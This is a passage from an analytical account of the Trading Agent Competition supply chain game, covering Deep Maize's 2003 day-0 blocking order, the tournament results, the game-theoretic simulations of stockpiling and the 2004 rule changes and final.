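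When the order worked, it affected rivals for more than a day. If Deep Maize has accepted 14,000 units for day 30, a rival that asks for the same component on day 1 will find almost nothing available before day 30. It can get parts by day 60 at about 74% of the base price, or by day 100 at about 64%. So an agent could still buy most of what it needed if it asked again promptly and requested late enough delivery dates.

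### The reputation penalty

According to Estelle and colleagues, orders like this were much discussed while the rules were being written, and the designers added a reputation mechanism to deter them. When an agent refused a supplier's offers, its later requests got lower priority.

The Michigan team decided the blocking order was worth the penalty. Most agents were concentrating on day 0, so there might be little competition for a supplier's attention on later days. The penalty also came too late to affect the blocking order, since no agent had refused anything by day 0.

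Deep Maize's purchases in the final suggest that the team was right. According to Kiekintveld and colleagues, it bought 69% of its components after day 0. From day 3 on, it paid an average of 0.630 times the base price, tied with Botticelli for the lowest among the five finalists still buying. The penalty might have hurt more if rivals had competed harder for capacity on those days.

### An ordinary first semifinal

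The semifinals began in Acapulco, Mexico, on 11 August, with eighteen agents in two heats of nine. Each heat played nine games, with each agent in six of them, and the top six advanced. The Michigan team was fairly confident of a top-six place and kept the blocking order in reserve. Instead, Deep Maize stockpiled moderately on day 0 for the first time.

Deep Maize's rivals had increased their own day-0 orders, and it came fourth in its heat with an average profit of $10.51 million. Its designers did not consider this a strong result, but it was enough to advance. TacTex-03 came only sixth in the other heat. Pardoe and Stone attribute this partly to the agent being the only one to play in all four of the heat's low-demand games. Network problems at the venue disrupted agents running there, particularly HarTAC and Jackaroo, and Jackaroo was eliminated.

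That evening the Michigan team hurried to prepare the blocking order for the next day. They had never been able to test it against other teams' agents.

### The second semifinal, with and without blocking

On 12 August the twelve remaining agents played in two heats of six, and the top three in each advanced to the final. Deep Maize's heat included the three best agents from the other half of the draw. Its designers watched the screen until the first large delivery arrived around day 30. Soon after the middle of the game, someone wrote in the competition's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?", and asked whether an administrator was around.

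The second heat had no blocking agent, and all six of its agents ordered heavily on day 0. Pardoe and Stone report that agents rarely had enough parts to start production before about day 50, and that often one still could not produce anything on day 100. They also report that TacTex-03 sometimes received its first large delivery from a supplier near the end of the game, leaving it short of one component for much of the game and with too much of it at the end. All six agents lost money on average.

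| Heat with Deep Maize blocking | Average profit ($M) | Heat without blocking | Average profit ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedAgent | 25.09 | Botticelli | −4.83 |
| Deep Maize | 15.28 | WhiteBear (Cornell) | −9.58 |
| PackaTAC | 8.70 | TacTex-03 | −15.54 |
| PSUTAC (Pennsylvania State) | −1.56 | Sirish | −20.21 |
| TAC-o-matic (Uppsala) | −13.50 | MinneTAC | −24.98 |
| HarTAC | −32.95 | UMBCTAC | −29.91 |

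HarTAC's score includes one game in which it lost its connection and finished with a loss of $364 million. Without that game, its average would have been $8.46 million, almost the same as PackaTAC's.

Estelle and colleagues counted the components that agents in each heat ordered from their day-0 requests. Leaving out HarTAC's disastrous game, the average for each combination of supplier and component was 27,377 in the blocking heat and 70,744 in the other heat. Those figures are about 25% and 64% of a supplier's nominal capacity for the whole game. Agents made an average profit of $7.02 million each with blocking and lost an average of $17.51 million each without it.

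The difference in orders is about what one would expect from how the blocking order worked. The difference in profits is harder to interpret because the two heats had different agents and their customer demand varied independently. The gains in the blocking heat were also uneven, and two agents lost money even in games unaffected by network trouble.

### The final

The six finalists played sixteen games on 13 August. RedAgent won with an average profit of $11.61 million, and Deep Maize came second with $9.47 million. The table combines these results with the purchasing figures that Kiekintveld and colleagues compiled. Prices are averages over the whole game, given as multiples of the base price.

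| Agent | Average profit ($M) | Components bought per game | Bought on day 0 | Days 1–2 | Later | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedAgent | 11.61 | 254,101 | 40.9% | 19.5% | 39.7% | 0.633 |
| Deep Maize | 9.47 | 226,423 | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.5% | 0.632 |
| TacTex-03 | 5.02 | 80,396 | 33.0% | 0.8% | 66.3% | 0.641 |
| Botticelli | 3.33 | 213,340 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.575 |
| PackaTAC | −1.68 | 117,545 | 20.4% | 3.8% | 75.8% | 0.734 |
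| WhiteBear | −3.45 | 53,571 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

Deep Maize got about 70,000 components on day 0, less than a third of the theoretical maximum, while RedAgent got about 104,000 and Botticelli about 88,000, so Deep Maize did not corner the market. Its blocking order limited what rivals could buy that day, but much still depended on chance.

RedAgent and PackaTAC coped because they could keep buying. PackaTAC had a restocking rule much like RedAgent's, and neither agent rejected offers because of the price. RedAgent also had a fallback for a bad start, which bought nearly 50,000 components on days 1 and 2 at an average of 82% of the base price. That was expensive compared with day 0, but it kept the factory supplied, and RedAgent bought more components overall than any other finalist.

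PackaTAC had less to lose on day 0. Dahlgren and Wurman (2004) explain in *PackaTAC* that they chose a low-risk approach to combat the mutually destructive strategies emerging in the qualifying rounds. The agent never bid for more customer orders than it could handle. It had already come first in its heat of the first semifinal, averaging $18.31 million with no blocking agent present. But in the final it paid the highest prices of the six agents and made a small loss, so coping with blocking did not guarantee a profit.

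After their chaotic semifinal heat, TacTex-03's designers had set it to order less on day 0 and to reject more of the offers it could not match with other parts. This change hurt it when the blocking order left it with fewer offers than usual, because it treated the matching parts as already taken by rivals and turned down many of those offers. Pardoe and Stone think it could probably have bought the matching parts over the following days, though at higher prices. But its later purchasing took a few days to start and covered only the next fifty days, when suppliers often had no capacity left. TacTex-03 bought only about a third as many components as RedAgent but still came third. WhiteBear did no later purchasing and bought enough components for only about 13,400 computers a game.

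The top three agents paid almost the same average price for parts, and Botticelli paid less than any of them but came fourth, so cheap parts do not explain the ranking. RedAgent's advantage was partly in selling, where its average prices were well above everyone else's. Pardoe and Stone, drawing on an analysis by RedAgent's own team, report that the agent bid on more customer requests than any other, seemed to bid higher, and appeared willing to keep computers in stock until prices improved.

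The blocking order could also cause problems for Deep Maize, since any parts it won came in one large delivery. Kiekintveld and colleagues examined one game of the final in which a very large delivery around day 30 left Deep Maize with a surplus that took over fifty days to use up.

### Did blocking raise everyone's profits?

*Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle et al., 2005), the journal version of the Michigan analysis, concluded that blocking had made the whole field more profitable, including Deep Maize. The tournament evidence supports this only weakly.

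Estelle and colleagues compare Deep Maize's fourth place in the first semifinal, which was based on six games, with its second place in the final, against presumably stronger opponents. But its average profit was slightly lower in the final.

For the field as a whole, they pooled the games of both semifinals and the final. Agents made an average profit of $3.97 million in games with blocking and an average loss of $4.02 million in games without it. They describe this difference as only marginally significant, and correcting for customer demand reduces it from $8.0 million to $6.6 million.

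The published averages imply only 21 games with blocking and 30 without. Much of the gap in average profit comes from heavy losses in the second heat on 12 August. Excluding that heat's nine games raises the average without blocking from a $4.02 million loss to a profit of about $1.8 million and shrinks the gap to about $2.2 million.

The two groups of games also had different agents. Most of the games without blocking included agents that never faced the blocking order, including the six eliminated in the first semifinal. Those six lost roughly $19 million each on average, while the twelve that advanced made $9.5 million. Some of the losses were probably due to network problems rather than stockpiling. Heavier day-0 buying also did not always go with lower profits. In the first semifinal, the heat that ordered more on day 0 (59,390 components per combination, against 46,989) made $2.97 million,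 while the other lost $3.05 million.

Network problems prevented Deep Maize from blocking in one game of the second semifinal and two of the final. These games allow the closest thing to a fair comparison, because its opponents were the same as in the other games of the round. The published averages imply that agents made about $12.5 million each in those three games, roughly three times the average with blocking. The Michigan team's account would predict the opposite. Three games can't settle the matter, though, since high demand in one or two of them could produce such a result. The network problems may also have weakened Deep Maize and left more customers for its rivals.

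Estelle and colleagues plotted the average profit in each game against customer demand and fitted one line to the games with blocking and another to those without. Profits rose with demand in both groups, but less steeply in the games with blocking. The lines cross, so blocking was associated with higher profits when demand was low and lower profits when it was very high. This is plausible, since the order limited day-0 stockpiling, which tended to lose money when demand was low and make money when it was high.

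## What simulation experiments showed about stockpiling and blocking

### Adjusting profits for customer demand

Estelle and colleagues could also use the fitted lines to correct their comparison for chance differences in customer demand. A game takes about an hour, so researchers can usually run only a few dozen of each kind, and average demand across so few games can easily be higher or lower than usual. Demand affects profits so strongly that a difference between two raw averages may mostly reflect a difference in demand.

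Their corrected figure, demand-adjusted profit, estimates what agents would earn on average over the whole range of demand that the rules can produce. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each game in the sample, find D, the average number of customer requests per day.
2. Fit a straight line to the agents' profits: profit = a + b × D.
3. Average the line over all possible values of D, weighting each by its probability.

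The probabilities come from the 200,000 demand histories described earlier. Playing that many games would have taken 22.8 years, but generating the histories from the demand formulas is quick. Because the line is straight, only the mean of the distribution, 196 requests a day, affects the answer:

demand-adjusted profit = a + b × 196 = average profit in the sample + b × (196 − average D in the sample)

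For example, suppose agents averaged $2 million in games with 170 requests a day, and each extra daily request was worth $0.15 million to an agent. Their demand-adjusted profit would be 2 + 0.15 × 26 = $5.9 million.

For the 2003 semifinals and final, the adjusted average was a profit of $5.20 million with blocking and a loss of $1.41 million without it. Both are better than the raw averages, so both groups of games had less demand than usual.

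A straight line is an approximation, and Estelle and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random error. Scores also depend on more than demand. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, made a similar adjustment for the 2005 and 2006 tournaments and found that demand accounted for 35% of the variation in average scores in 2005 and 46% in 2006. Adjusting for demand also cannot correct for the different agents that played in the games with and without blocking, so the Michigan team needed an experiment in which they controlled who played.

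### Estimating a game by playing it

An agent in the supply chain game makes five kinds of decision on each of 220 days, with little information about its rivals, so nobody can list every possible strategy and what it would earn. The Michigan team instead used empirical game-theoretic analysis. They picked a few strategies, ran the game many times with different combinations of them, and recorded the average profits. These averages form a small payoff table like the one for the two fishing boats, and the team looked for equilibria in that table.

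The method was only a few years old at the time. A survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, traces the first published example to a 2001 doctoral thesis by William Walsh, which was also about supply chains. According to the survey, the Trading Agent Competition drove much of the Michigan group's later work on the method. Independent teams had written the competing strategies, and understanding how those strategies affected one another often took careful analysis afterwards.

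For the day-0 question, Estelle and colleagues used three versions of their own agent, Deep Maize, which differed only in what they did on day 0:

- The stockpiling version requested large quantities of components from every supplier.
- The baseline version treated day 0 like any other day, as Deep Maize had done in July.
- The blocking version sent the order that Deep Maize had used in August.

All six players in the game have the same options and face the same conditions, so only the number of agents using each strategy matters. This keeps the experiment manageable. With n players and S strategies, the number of different strategy profiles is

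(n + S − 1)! / (n! × (S − 1)!)

If six agents each choose between stockpiling and baseline, there are 7 possible profiles, from no stockpilers to six. If one agent always blocks and the other five choose between the same two strategies, there are 6 more. Allowing any number of agents to block raises the total to 28. The team ran at least 30 games for each of the 13 profiles with at most one blocker, or at least 390 hours of play, and calculated the demand-adjusted profit of each strategy in each profile.

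### Six agents and no blocker

Without a blocker, each additional stockpiler reduced the six agents' combined profit by an average of $20.9 million, or about $3.5 million per agent. The simulations still gave teams good reason to stockpile, because the only pure equilibrium (one in which each agent sticks to a single strategy) had four stockpilers and two baseline agents.

In the simulations, four stockpilers and two baseline agents formed an equilibrium because no agent could earn more by switching strategy. A baseline agent that switched would become the fifth stockpiler and earn less, and a stockpiler that switched would leave three stockpilers and also earn less. In each of the other six profiles, some agent could earn more by switching. An agent therefore did better by stockpiling if up to three of its five rivals stockpiled, and better by buying normally if four or five did.

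In the experiment, the discount on early parts outweighed the risk of a surplus until most agents were stockpiling. It had not been clear from the pricing rule alone whether an agent could profit by holding back from stockpiling.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent stockpiles with probability 0.82 and loses $9.59 million on average. An average of 4.9 of the six agents stockpile, and at least five do in about 70% of games.

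If combined profit falls in a straight line as stockpilers are added, these figures suggest that each agent would make roughly $7.5 million in a game with six baseline agents and lose roughly $13 million in a game with six stockpilers.

It is less clear why the losses were so large, since at average demand agents could in principle have used all the half-price parts at a profit. Low-demand games must account for some of the losses, and late deliveries, mismatched parts and undercutting probably account for much of the rest.

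### Why this was not quite a prisoner's dilemma

The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by choosing a particular option, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off if everyone chooses it than if no one does.

The second half of the definition fits, since six baseline agents would have earned far more than six stockpilers, but the first half doesn't, because stockpiling stopped being the better choice once four rivals were doing it. The fishing boats are a closer match, since each skipper does better at the near ground only if the other stays away.

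With about 30 games per profile, the exact point at which stockpiling stopped being profitable is uncertain. It may also differ for other agents, which could use a large stock of parts more or less effectively.

Another model shows what a true prisoner's dilemma might look like in a supply chain. In *Overordering Games in Supply Chains*, Goncalves and Sterman (2005) studied retailers who order more than they need from a supplier and cancel the excess later. Without suitable incentives, retailers who must commit to a single strategy all inflate their orders, although they would earn more if they all ordered honestly. The right to cancel is probably an important difference from the 2003 game, because a retailer that can cancel risks little by ordering too much. An agent in the 2003 game could turn down an offer the next day, but once it had accepted, it had to pay for the parts even if it could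 not use them. The more its rivals had bought, the greater the risk of being left with parts it could not use.

The distinction made little difference to the field as a whole because, by the same rough estimate, four stockpilers were enough to eliminate the agents' combined profits. But it means that a team whose agent held back while most others stockpiled was not necessarily making a mistake.

### What happened when one agent blocked

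With a blocking agent in the game, the number of stockpilers among the other five had no significant effect on total profits. The difference in profit between stockpiling and baseline agents also fell, from around $10 million to around $1 million.

Estelle and colleagues used ε-Nash equilibrium to measure how much the choice between stockpiling and baseline still mattered. They assumed that all agents mixed the two strategies in the same proportions, then calculated the most an agent could gain by switching strategy, across all possible proportions. This maximum was $10.6 million without a blocker and $0.97 million with one.

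The table gives the symmetric equilibria. The last row is for agents free to choose any of the three strategies, and its probabilities and profit come from Wellman's talk slides, *Exploring Trading Strategy Spaces*.

| | Stockpile | Baseline | Block | Average profit ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 0.82 | 0.18 | not allowed | −9.59 |
| One fixed blocker, first equilibrium | 0.03 | 0.97 | not allowed | 5.92 |
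| One fixed blocker, second equilibrium | 0.99 | 0.01 | not allowed | 7.01 |
| Free choice of all three | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 5.78 |

In the two middle rows, the probabilities and profits are for the five agents that do not block. Nearly all of them use the baseline strategy in one equilibrium, and nearly all try to stockpile in the other. There are also three pure equilibria, with zero, two and four stockpilers. This pattern is what one would expect if the two strategies were about equally good and random error decided which looked better in each profile. (Wellman's slides give 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.03 and 0.97, but the discrepancy matters little because the choice between the strategies matters little.) More importantly, with a blocker present, the other agents each made $15.5 million to $16.6 million more than in the equilibrium without one.

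When any agent could block, the four pure equilibria had between one and three blockers. The old equilibrium of four stockpilers and two baseline agents was no longer an equilibrium, so at least one of those six agents could have earned more by blocking. A team that cared only about its own profit would therefore have had reason to block, as Deep Maize did.

In the mixed equilibrium, an average of 3.5 of the six agents try to block, and the chance that none does is about one in 180. One likely reason they don't all try is that an agent can benefit from another's blocking without doing it itself. Another is that a supplier that has reserved capacity for one blocking order has no room for a second.

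### How a hostile order could help its victims

Blocking made parts more expensive for the other agents because they had to buy most of them after day 0. These agents could still end up better off because they and all their competitors bought fewer parts before demand was known.

An agent that stockpiles gets parts at half price, but its extra computers push down selling prices for all six agents, so it bears only part of the resulting loss. In the simulations, when up to three others were already stockpiling, an agent that joined them raised its own profit but lowered the six agents' combined profit, which means its rivals lost more than it gained.

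If only one agent holds back from stockpiling, its rivals' surplus still lowers its selling prices. A blocking order takes the discount away from several agents at once, so they buy as the game goes on and can adjust to the demand they see. This limits supply a little like a production quota would, without the agents having to negotiate one.

The same reasoning suggests that blocking helps agents only when they would otherwise stockpile. By the rough estimate above, six baseline agents, which buy moderately, would have made about $7.5 million each, slightly more than agents made in either equilibrium with a blocker. The blocking order recovered most of the profit that agents had lost through stockpiling.

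"Everyone" here also means the six agents. When too many computers reach the market, customers pay less. Wellman and colleagues describe the 2003 tournament as prone to "ruinous price cutting". Some of the extra profit with blocking presumably came from customers who would otherwise have bought computers very cheaply, and the scoring doesn't include their losses.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

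The experiment avoids the main weakness of the tournament comparison. The same stockpiling and baseline programs played with and without a blocker, in many more games than in the tournament. The difference in profits was more than twice the adjusted difference in the tournament. There are still several reasons for caution.

Blocking made the stockpiling and baseline agents almost equally profitable. These two versions of Deep Maize differed only in their day-0 requests. If a blocking order prevents the suppliers from filling those requests, the stockpiler plays like the baseline agent from the next day, so the two should earn about the same. The result confirms that the order usually worked, but it provides little evidence about how blocking would affect rivals that had no good way of buying parts later.

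Some tournament agents did not buy steadily after day 0. Cornell's WhiteBear bought nothing after that day in the 2003 final, and TacTex-03 was slow to start buying again. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that a blocking strategy badly hurt some agents in the 2004 final because they could not get crucial components. The finding that blocking raises everyone's profits therefore applies to agents that can recover from it. All the agents in the experiment could, because they were based on Deep Maize, which was built to buy steadily throughout the game.

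Using six versions of one agent may also have exaggerated the cost of stockpiling. When Jordan and colleagues ran the 2005 entries of six teams against one another in over 2,000 games, every agent did badly against several copies of itself. They suggest that copies compete for the same opportunities, buy parts on the same days and make the same forecasts. They admit that this raises questions about the method, since teams design agents to beat other teams' agents. Six stockpiling Deep Maizes would have sent similar requests on the same day and then tried to sell similar computers. A more varied field might have lost less. The bias could partly cancel out, though, since six baseline copies would also have interfered with one another.

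The choice of strategies was also narrow. An equilibrium here means only that no agent can gain by switching to another tested strategy. The Michigan team did not test, for example, an agent that stockpiled moderately or one that combined large day-0 orders with RedAgent's expensive fallback, and either might have changed the equilibria.

The simulation time needed grows quickly as strategies are added. Six strategies produce 462 profiles, and playing 30 games of each, one after another, would take about 19 months. Jordan and colleagues reduced this time by using a computing cluster and by assigning each strategy to two agents at a time, which cut the number of profiles to 56.

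Random error affects some of these results more than others. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, Kiekintveld (2008) tested several ways of choosing a strategy from estimated payoffs and found that choices based on a simple equilibrium analysis quickly got worse as the estimates became noisier. The exact equilibria with a blocker present depend on differences of less than $1 million, so they could easily change with more games. The large drop in profits as agents stockpile is much less likely to change.

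As a rough check on that drop, the tournament results are mixed. In the second semifinal heat, all six agents ordered heavily on day 0 with no blocker present, and they lost an average of $17.5 million each, not far from the $13 million loss that the experiment implies for six stockpilers. But in the second seeding round in July, when most of the field was already stockpiling, agents made an average profit of $8.8 million. Pardoe and Stone attributed this to weak and missing opponents, which had made early buying look better than it was. If so, the experiment's result applies to games with six competent agents, and few of the July games had six.

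Estelle and colleagues were analysing a tactic they had invented, using versions of their own agent. They argue that studying a competition reduces bias because other people design the game and choose the opponents. That is fair for the tournament, but in the experiment they chose all the strategies themselves. They acknowledge that their results are narrow in scope. Jordan and colleagues later wrote that the experiment had confirmed the Michigan account of 2003, but two of those three authors had also worked on the original study.

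An outside team could not have run a broader test without its rivals' programs. The competition set up a public repository of agents only after the 2005 tournament, and by then the organisers had changed the supplier rules that made stockpiling attractive.

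## The 2004 rule changes and the tournament that followed

By the end of the 2003 tournament, day-0 orders were deciding many games and overshadowing the scheduling, bidding and inventory problems the game was built to study. Deliveries were also erratic. Zhang complains that agents could not plan production around parts that arrived at random, so most of the usual business methods for scheduling, forecasting prices and managing costs were useless to the agents' developers.

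For 2004 the designers gave suppliers a new pricing formula, divided the customer market into segments and introduced a storage cost. According to Kiekintveld and colleagues, all three changes were meant to weaken the incentive to buy on day 0.

### A price that rose with the size of the request

In 2003 the size of a request did not affect its own price. The new formula changed that. He, Rogers and colleagues, in *Designing and Evaluating an Adaptive Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management Applications*, describe the 2004 rules from the point of view of their own agent, the University of Southampton's SouthamptonSCM. A supplier's price still rose as its free capacity fell, but it now also rose with the quantity requested. The 2003 formula behaves this way if the supplier first subtracts the requested units from its free capacity:

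price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × (free capacity − quantity requested) / nominal capacity)

This formula is reconstructed, not quoted from the 2004 specification, but it fits the prices that agents paid that year. On day 0 of a 2003 game, 8,800 units of the component with a base price of $1,000, for delivery by day 30, cost $500 each. Under the reconstructed formula they would cost 1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 6,200/15,000), or about $793.

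The change most hurt agents that ordered everything for the earliest possible delivery, as TacTex-03 had in 2003. A large batch due that early uses up nearly all the supplier's capacity before the delivery date, so it would now cost close to the full base price.

But day 0 was still the cheapest day to buy, because suppliers began the game with no orders to fill. An agent could also keep its price down by asking for later delivery, because the same quantity would then be a smaller share of what the supplier could make by the delivery date. SouthamptonSCM asked for five batches of each component from each supplier, 15,000 units in all. The table applies the reconstructed formula to each batch, assuming an idle supplier.

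| Delivery day | Units | Nominal capacity by then | 2003 price (× base) | Reconstructed 2004 price (× base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 12,500 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 70 | 3,500 | 35,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 110 | 5,000 | 55,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The average comes to 0.57 times the base price. In the 2004 final, SouthamptonSCM paid an average of 0.58 times the base price for its processors, 81% of which it ordered on day 0. One agent's prices can't confirm the formula, but they suggest that an agent that staggered its deliveries lost only a small part of the old discount. If suppliers filled all its requests, SouthamptonSCM had parts for 60,000 computers, more than the 48,000 HarTAC had ordered parts for in 2003.

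### The storage cost and the segmented market

The storage cost was a daily charge on everything in an agent's warehouse, set as a yearly percentage of its value. It was meant to make it expensive to keep parts for months. By the later rounds of the 2004 tournament, the organisers had multiplied the rate by five, to an average of 100% a year, so the original average was presumably about 20%.

At the original storage fee of 20% a year, keeping a $1,000 part for three months costs $50. Buying the same part on day 0 instead of later saved between $130 and $300 in the 2003 final, so the fee left most of the saving intact. At 100% a year, three months' storage costs $250, which could cancel the saving.

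However, the fee applied only to parts already in the warehouse. An agent could still take the main risk of stockpiling, which was committing itself to parts before demand was known, without paying a fee. On day 0 it could order parts for half the game and pay nothing to store them until they arrived. The Southampton team chose their delivery dates to get a steady stream of components in the early and middle parts of the game.

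The third change divided the computer models into a low, a middle and a high range. Customer requests for each range followed a separate random walk, with the same kind of trend that had driven the single market in 2003, as He, Rogers and colleagues describe in a later paper on their agent, *Designing a Successful Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management*. Shortly before the 2004 final, Ketter and colleagues wrote that they expected this to even out total demand, so that games would no longer divide clearly into high-demand and low-demand ones.

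That expectation is sound, because three independent markets seldom rise or fall together. If they are equally large and each has the same relative variation as the old market, the standard deviation of average demand falls from 77 requests a day to about 45.

Segmentation made demand steadier, but it is less obvious that steadier demand discourages early buying. Stockpilers had lost most heavily in low-demand games, which segmentation made rarer. They now had to guess which range would sell, but many parts were useful in all three. In the later paper's example, one component goes into 40% of the models in the low range, 50% in the middle range and 60% in the high range. Segmentation may therefore have made a large day-0 order less risky, which would have worked against the other two changes.

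### Stockpiling continues

Agents continued to buy heavily on day 0 in the 2004 qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage cost fivefold for the remaining rounds.

This did not work either. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that, in games without a blocking agent, agents ordered 14% more components from their day-0 requests in 2004 than in 2003. By their figures, the 2004 day-0 orders equaled about half of the suppliers' nominal capacity for a whole game. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, later concluded that no reasonable storage cost would have been likely to stop the heavy day-0 ordering.

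Orders might have grown by even more than 14% under the old rules, because the teams that entered in 2004 knew about early buying from the start, while most of the 2003 field had discovered it only in July.

The Southampton team say they kept ordering on day 0 because they had found in practice games that a fairly large order was still profitable despite the storage cost. They aimed to order just enough for a game with low demand and to buy more later if customers wanted it. Deep Maize had held back in the early rounds of 2003 and then tried to stop everyone else, but in 2004 it too requested 11,800 units of each component from each supplier on day 0, with staggered delivery dates.

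After the tournament, the Southampton team ran experiments in which SouthamptonSCM played against two variants that bought parts in the same way but priced computers differently, one high and one low. The organisers' standard practice agents, which order parts only after winning a customer's order, filled the remaining places. The three kinds of day-0 buyer all did much better than the practice agents, which often delivered late and paid penalties. But when the team replaced practice agents with more copies of the high-pricing variant, raising the number of day-0 buyers from three to four and then five, results got worse for every kind of agent. In some of these games, late deliveries of parts stopped SouthamptonSCM's factory for about 20 days. Stronger competition probably explains part of the decline, since the practice agents were weak.

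### Why the 2003 blocking order no longer paid

Deep Maize's blocking order in 2003 relied on cheap partial offers for the agent's own supply of parts, and the new pricing formula made these offers expensive. A partial offer includes everything the supplier can still make by the requested date. Because this leaves no free capacity, the agent pays the full base price under the reconstructed formula. At a base price of $1,000 per component, a partial delivery of 14,000 units would have cost $7 million in 2003 and about $14 million in 2004. Kiekintveld and colleagues confirm that partial offers had very high prices under the 2004 rules.

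An agent could still block its rivals and turn down all the offers, but it then had to buy its own parts later, with a bad reputation among suppliers.

### FreeAgent's version

In the final, the agent FreeAgent found a cheaper way to do this. It ordered processors on day 0, as most agents did, and sent blocking orders only for motherboards, memory and hard disks.

Kiekintveld and colleagues explain why this was a good choice. On average, the processor accounts for half the cost of a computer's parts, so FreeAgent kept the day-0 discount on processors, where it was worth most. It gave up the discount on cheap parts, which rivals needed to build a computer however many processors they had. Zhang saw a more basic weakness in the rules: suppliers did not make more when demand rose, so an agent could corner the market in one component, typically the cheapest.

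The block was far from complete. Each of the cheaper components came from two suppliers, and a random draw decided when FreeAgent's turn came, as it had for Deep Maize the year before. Four of FreeAgent's five rivals still placed between 29% and 54% of their orders for these parts on day 0. One of them, Mr.UMBC, also sent blocking requests for some of the cheaper parts, but it ranked them so low that they probably had no effect.

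### The 2004 final

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon organizes supply chain trading agent competition* (2004), 32 teams took part that year, including one from Carnegie Mellon, which had stayed out of the first tournament because it designed the game. The best 24 agents met at Columbia University in New York from 20 to 22 July. The six that got through the quarterfinals and semifinals played 14 games. The table gives averages per game, with amounts in millions of dollars.

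| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Spent on parts | Storage | Computers sold | Unsold processors | Other unsold parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | 10.28 | 99.06 | 80.94 | 7.14 | 54,660 | 3,516 | 5,956 |
| Mr.UMBC | 8.65 | 94.14 | 76.49 | 8.39 | 56,748 | 713 | 15,769 |
| UMTac-04 | 6.52 | 83.59 | 67.21 | 8.97 | 56,341 | 1,832 | 2,588 |
| Botticelli | 0.44 | 25.83 | 23.74 | 0.39 | 17,290 | 475 | 1,497 |
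| Deep Maize | −5.12 | 56.24 | 48.32 | 9.59 | 33,166 | 12,153 | 10,200 |
| SouthamptonSCM | −10.41 | 71.37 | 69.25 | 11.34 | 41,798 | 13,651 | 43,922 |

The six agents together made $10.4 million a game and paid $45.8 million in storage costs. The higher storage fee had become a major expense, but it had not led most of them to buy later.

The next table shows when each agent ordered its parts, as a percentage of its total for each type, and the average price it paid, as a multiple of the base price.

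| Agent | Processors: day 0 / day 1 / later | Price | Other parts: day 0 / day 1 / later | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | 61 / 5 / 34 | 0.60 | 0 / 5 / 95 | 0.88 |
| Mr.UMBC | 57 / 16 / 27 | 0.61 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 0.71 |
| UMTac-04 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 0.56 | 39 / 60 / 1 | 0.61 |
| Botticelli | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.74 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.70 |
| Deep Maize | 90 / 1 / 9 | 0.58 | 46 / 2 / 52 | 0.65 |
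| SouthamptonSCM | 81 / 0 / 19 | 0.58 | 54 / 38 / 7 | 0.71 |

UMTac-04 responded to the blocking order by simply requesting parts again the next day. Once FreeAgent had turned down the suppliers' offers, most of their capacity was free again and prices were still fairly low. UMTac-04 bought 60% of its cheaper parts on day 1 and paid less for them than any other finalist. It then bought almost nothing for the rest of the game and finished with a profit of $6.5 million, so stockpiling could still be profitable in 2004, even for an agent that had been blocked. Mr.UMBC also placed large orders on day 1 but kept buying afterwards.

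Botticelli went to the other extreme. It sent large requests on day 0 but declined every offer, and bought parts and started production much later. Its components arrived on day 160 on average, when little time remained and competition for customers was stiff, so it sold less than a third as many computers as the leaders. It still came fourth with a small profit because it avoided the losses that two of the stockpilers made on unused parts.

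Deep Maize ordered 90% of its processors on day 0 but had trouble getting the parts to go with them. It made no large orders on day 1 and bought in smaller amounts throughout the game, much as FreeAgent did. But FreeAgent paid 0.88 times the base price for the cheaper parts, apparently with little regard to cost, while Deep Maize paid 0.65. Kiekintveld and colleagues, who built Deep Maize, think it was probably too selective. By holding out for cheap memory or motherboards, it left unused processors that had cost much more.

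SouthamptonSCM's failure is harder to explain from the totals. It had the third-highest score in the seeding round and came first in its semifinal. In one semifinal game, which its designers picked at random, its factory utilization was 76%, compared with 58% for FreeAgent and 61% for Mr.UMBC. In the final it also placed large orders on day 1, and it bought one processor for every three other parts, the ratio that a computer needs. But it evidently bought those other parts in the wrong proportions. Kiekintveld and colleagues found large differences between its early orders for different components, and it did not correct the imbalance later. Its designers blame the blocking requests, which sometimes delayed deliveries until about day 70 and left it unable to make many sales.

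At the average prices each agent paid, SouthamptonSCM finished a game with about $17 million worth of unused parts and Deep Maize with about $8.6 million. Both figures are larger than the agents' losses. None of the other four agents wasted more than about $4 million. These rough estimates assume that the processor accounted for half the base price of the parts in the computer model whose parts totaled $1,850.

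In the Michigan experiment, a blocking order for every component raised the other agents' profits. FreeAgent blocked only some components, so its rivals stocked up on processors and some then lacked the other parts needed to use them. This partial block probably did more damage than a complete one would have, although the same six agents played no unblocked games for comparison.

FreeAgent won by selling its computers at higher prices than UMTac-04, even though it sold slightly fewer of them and spent $13.7 million a game more on parts. It got an average of 0.90 times the base price of a computer's parts, compared with 0.74 for UMTac-04. It also saved $1.8 million in storage costs because it bought the cheaper parts gradually.

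Much of the difference in selling prices came from when each agent sold. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that four factors explained 65% of the variation in computer prices: the day of the game, customer demand, the number of competing bids and agents' stocks of finished computers. FreeAgent tended to sell when demand was higher and stocks were lower. The blocking order may have helped by keeping other agents' computers off the market, and agents left nearly 40% of customer demand unmet. But Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 would have shared that benefit without giving up their cheap parts.

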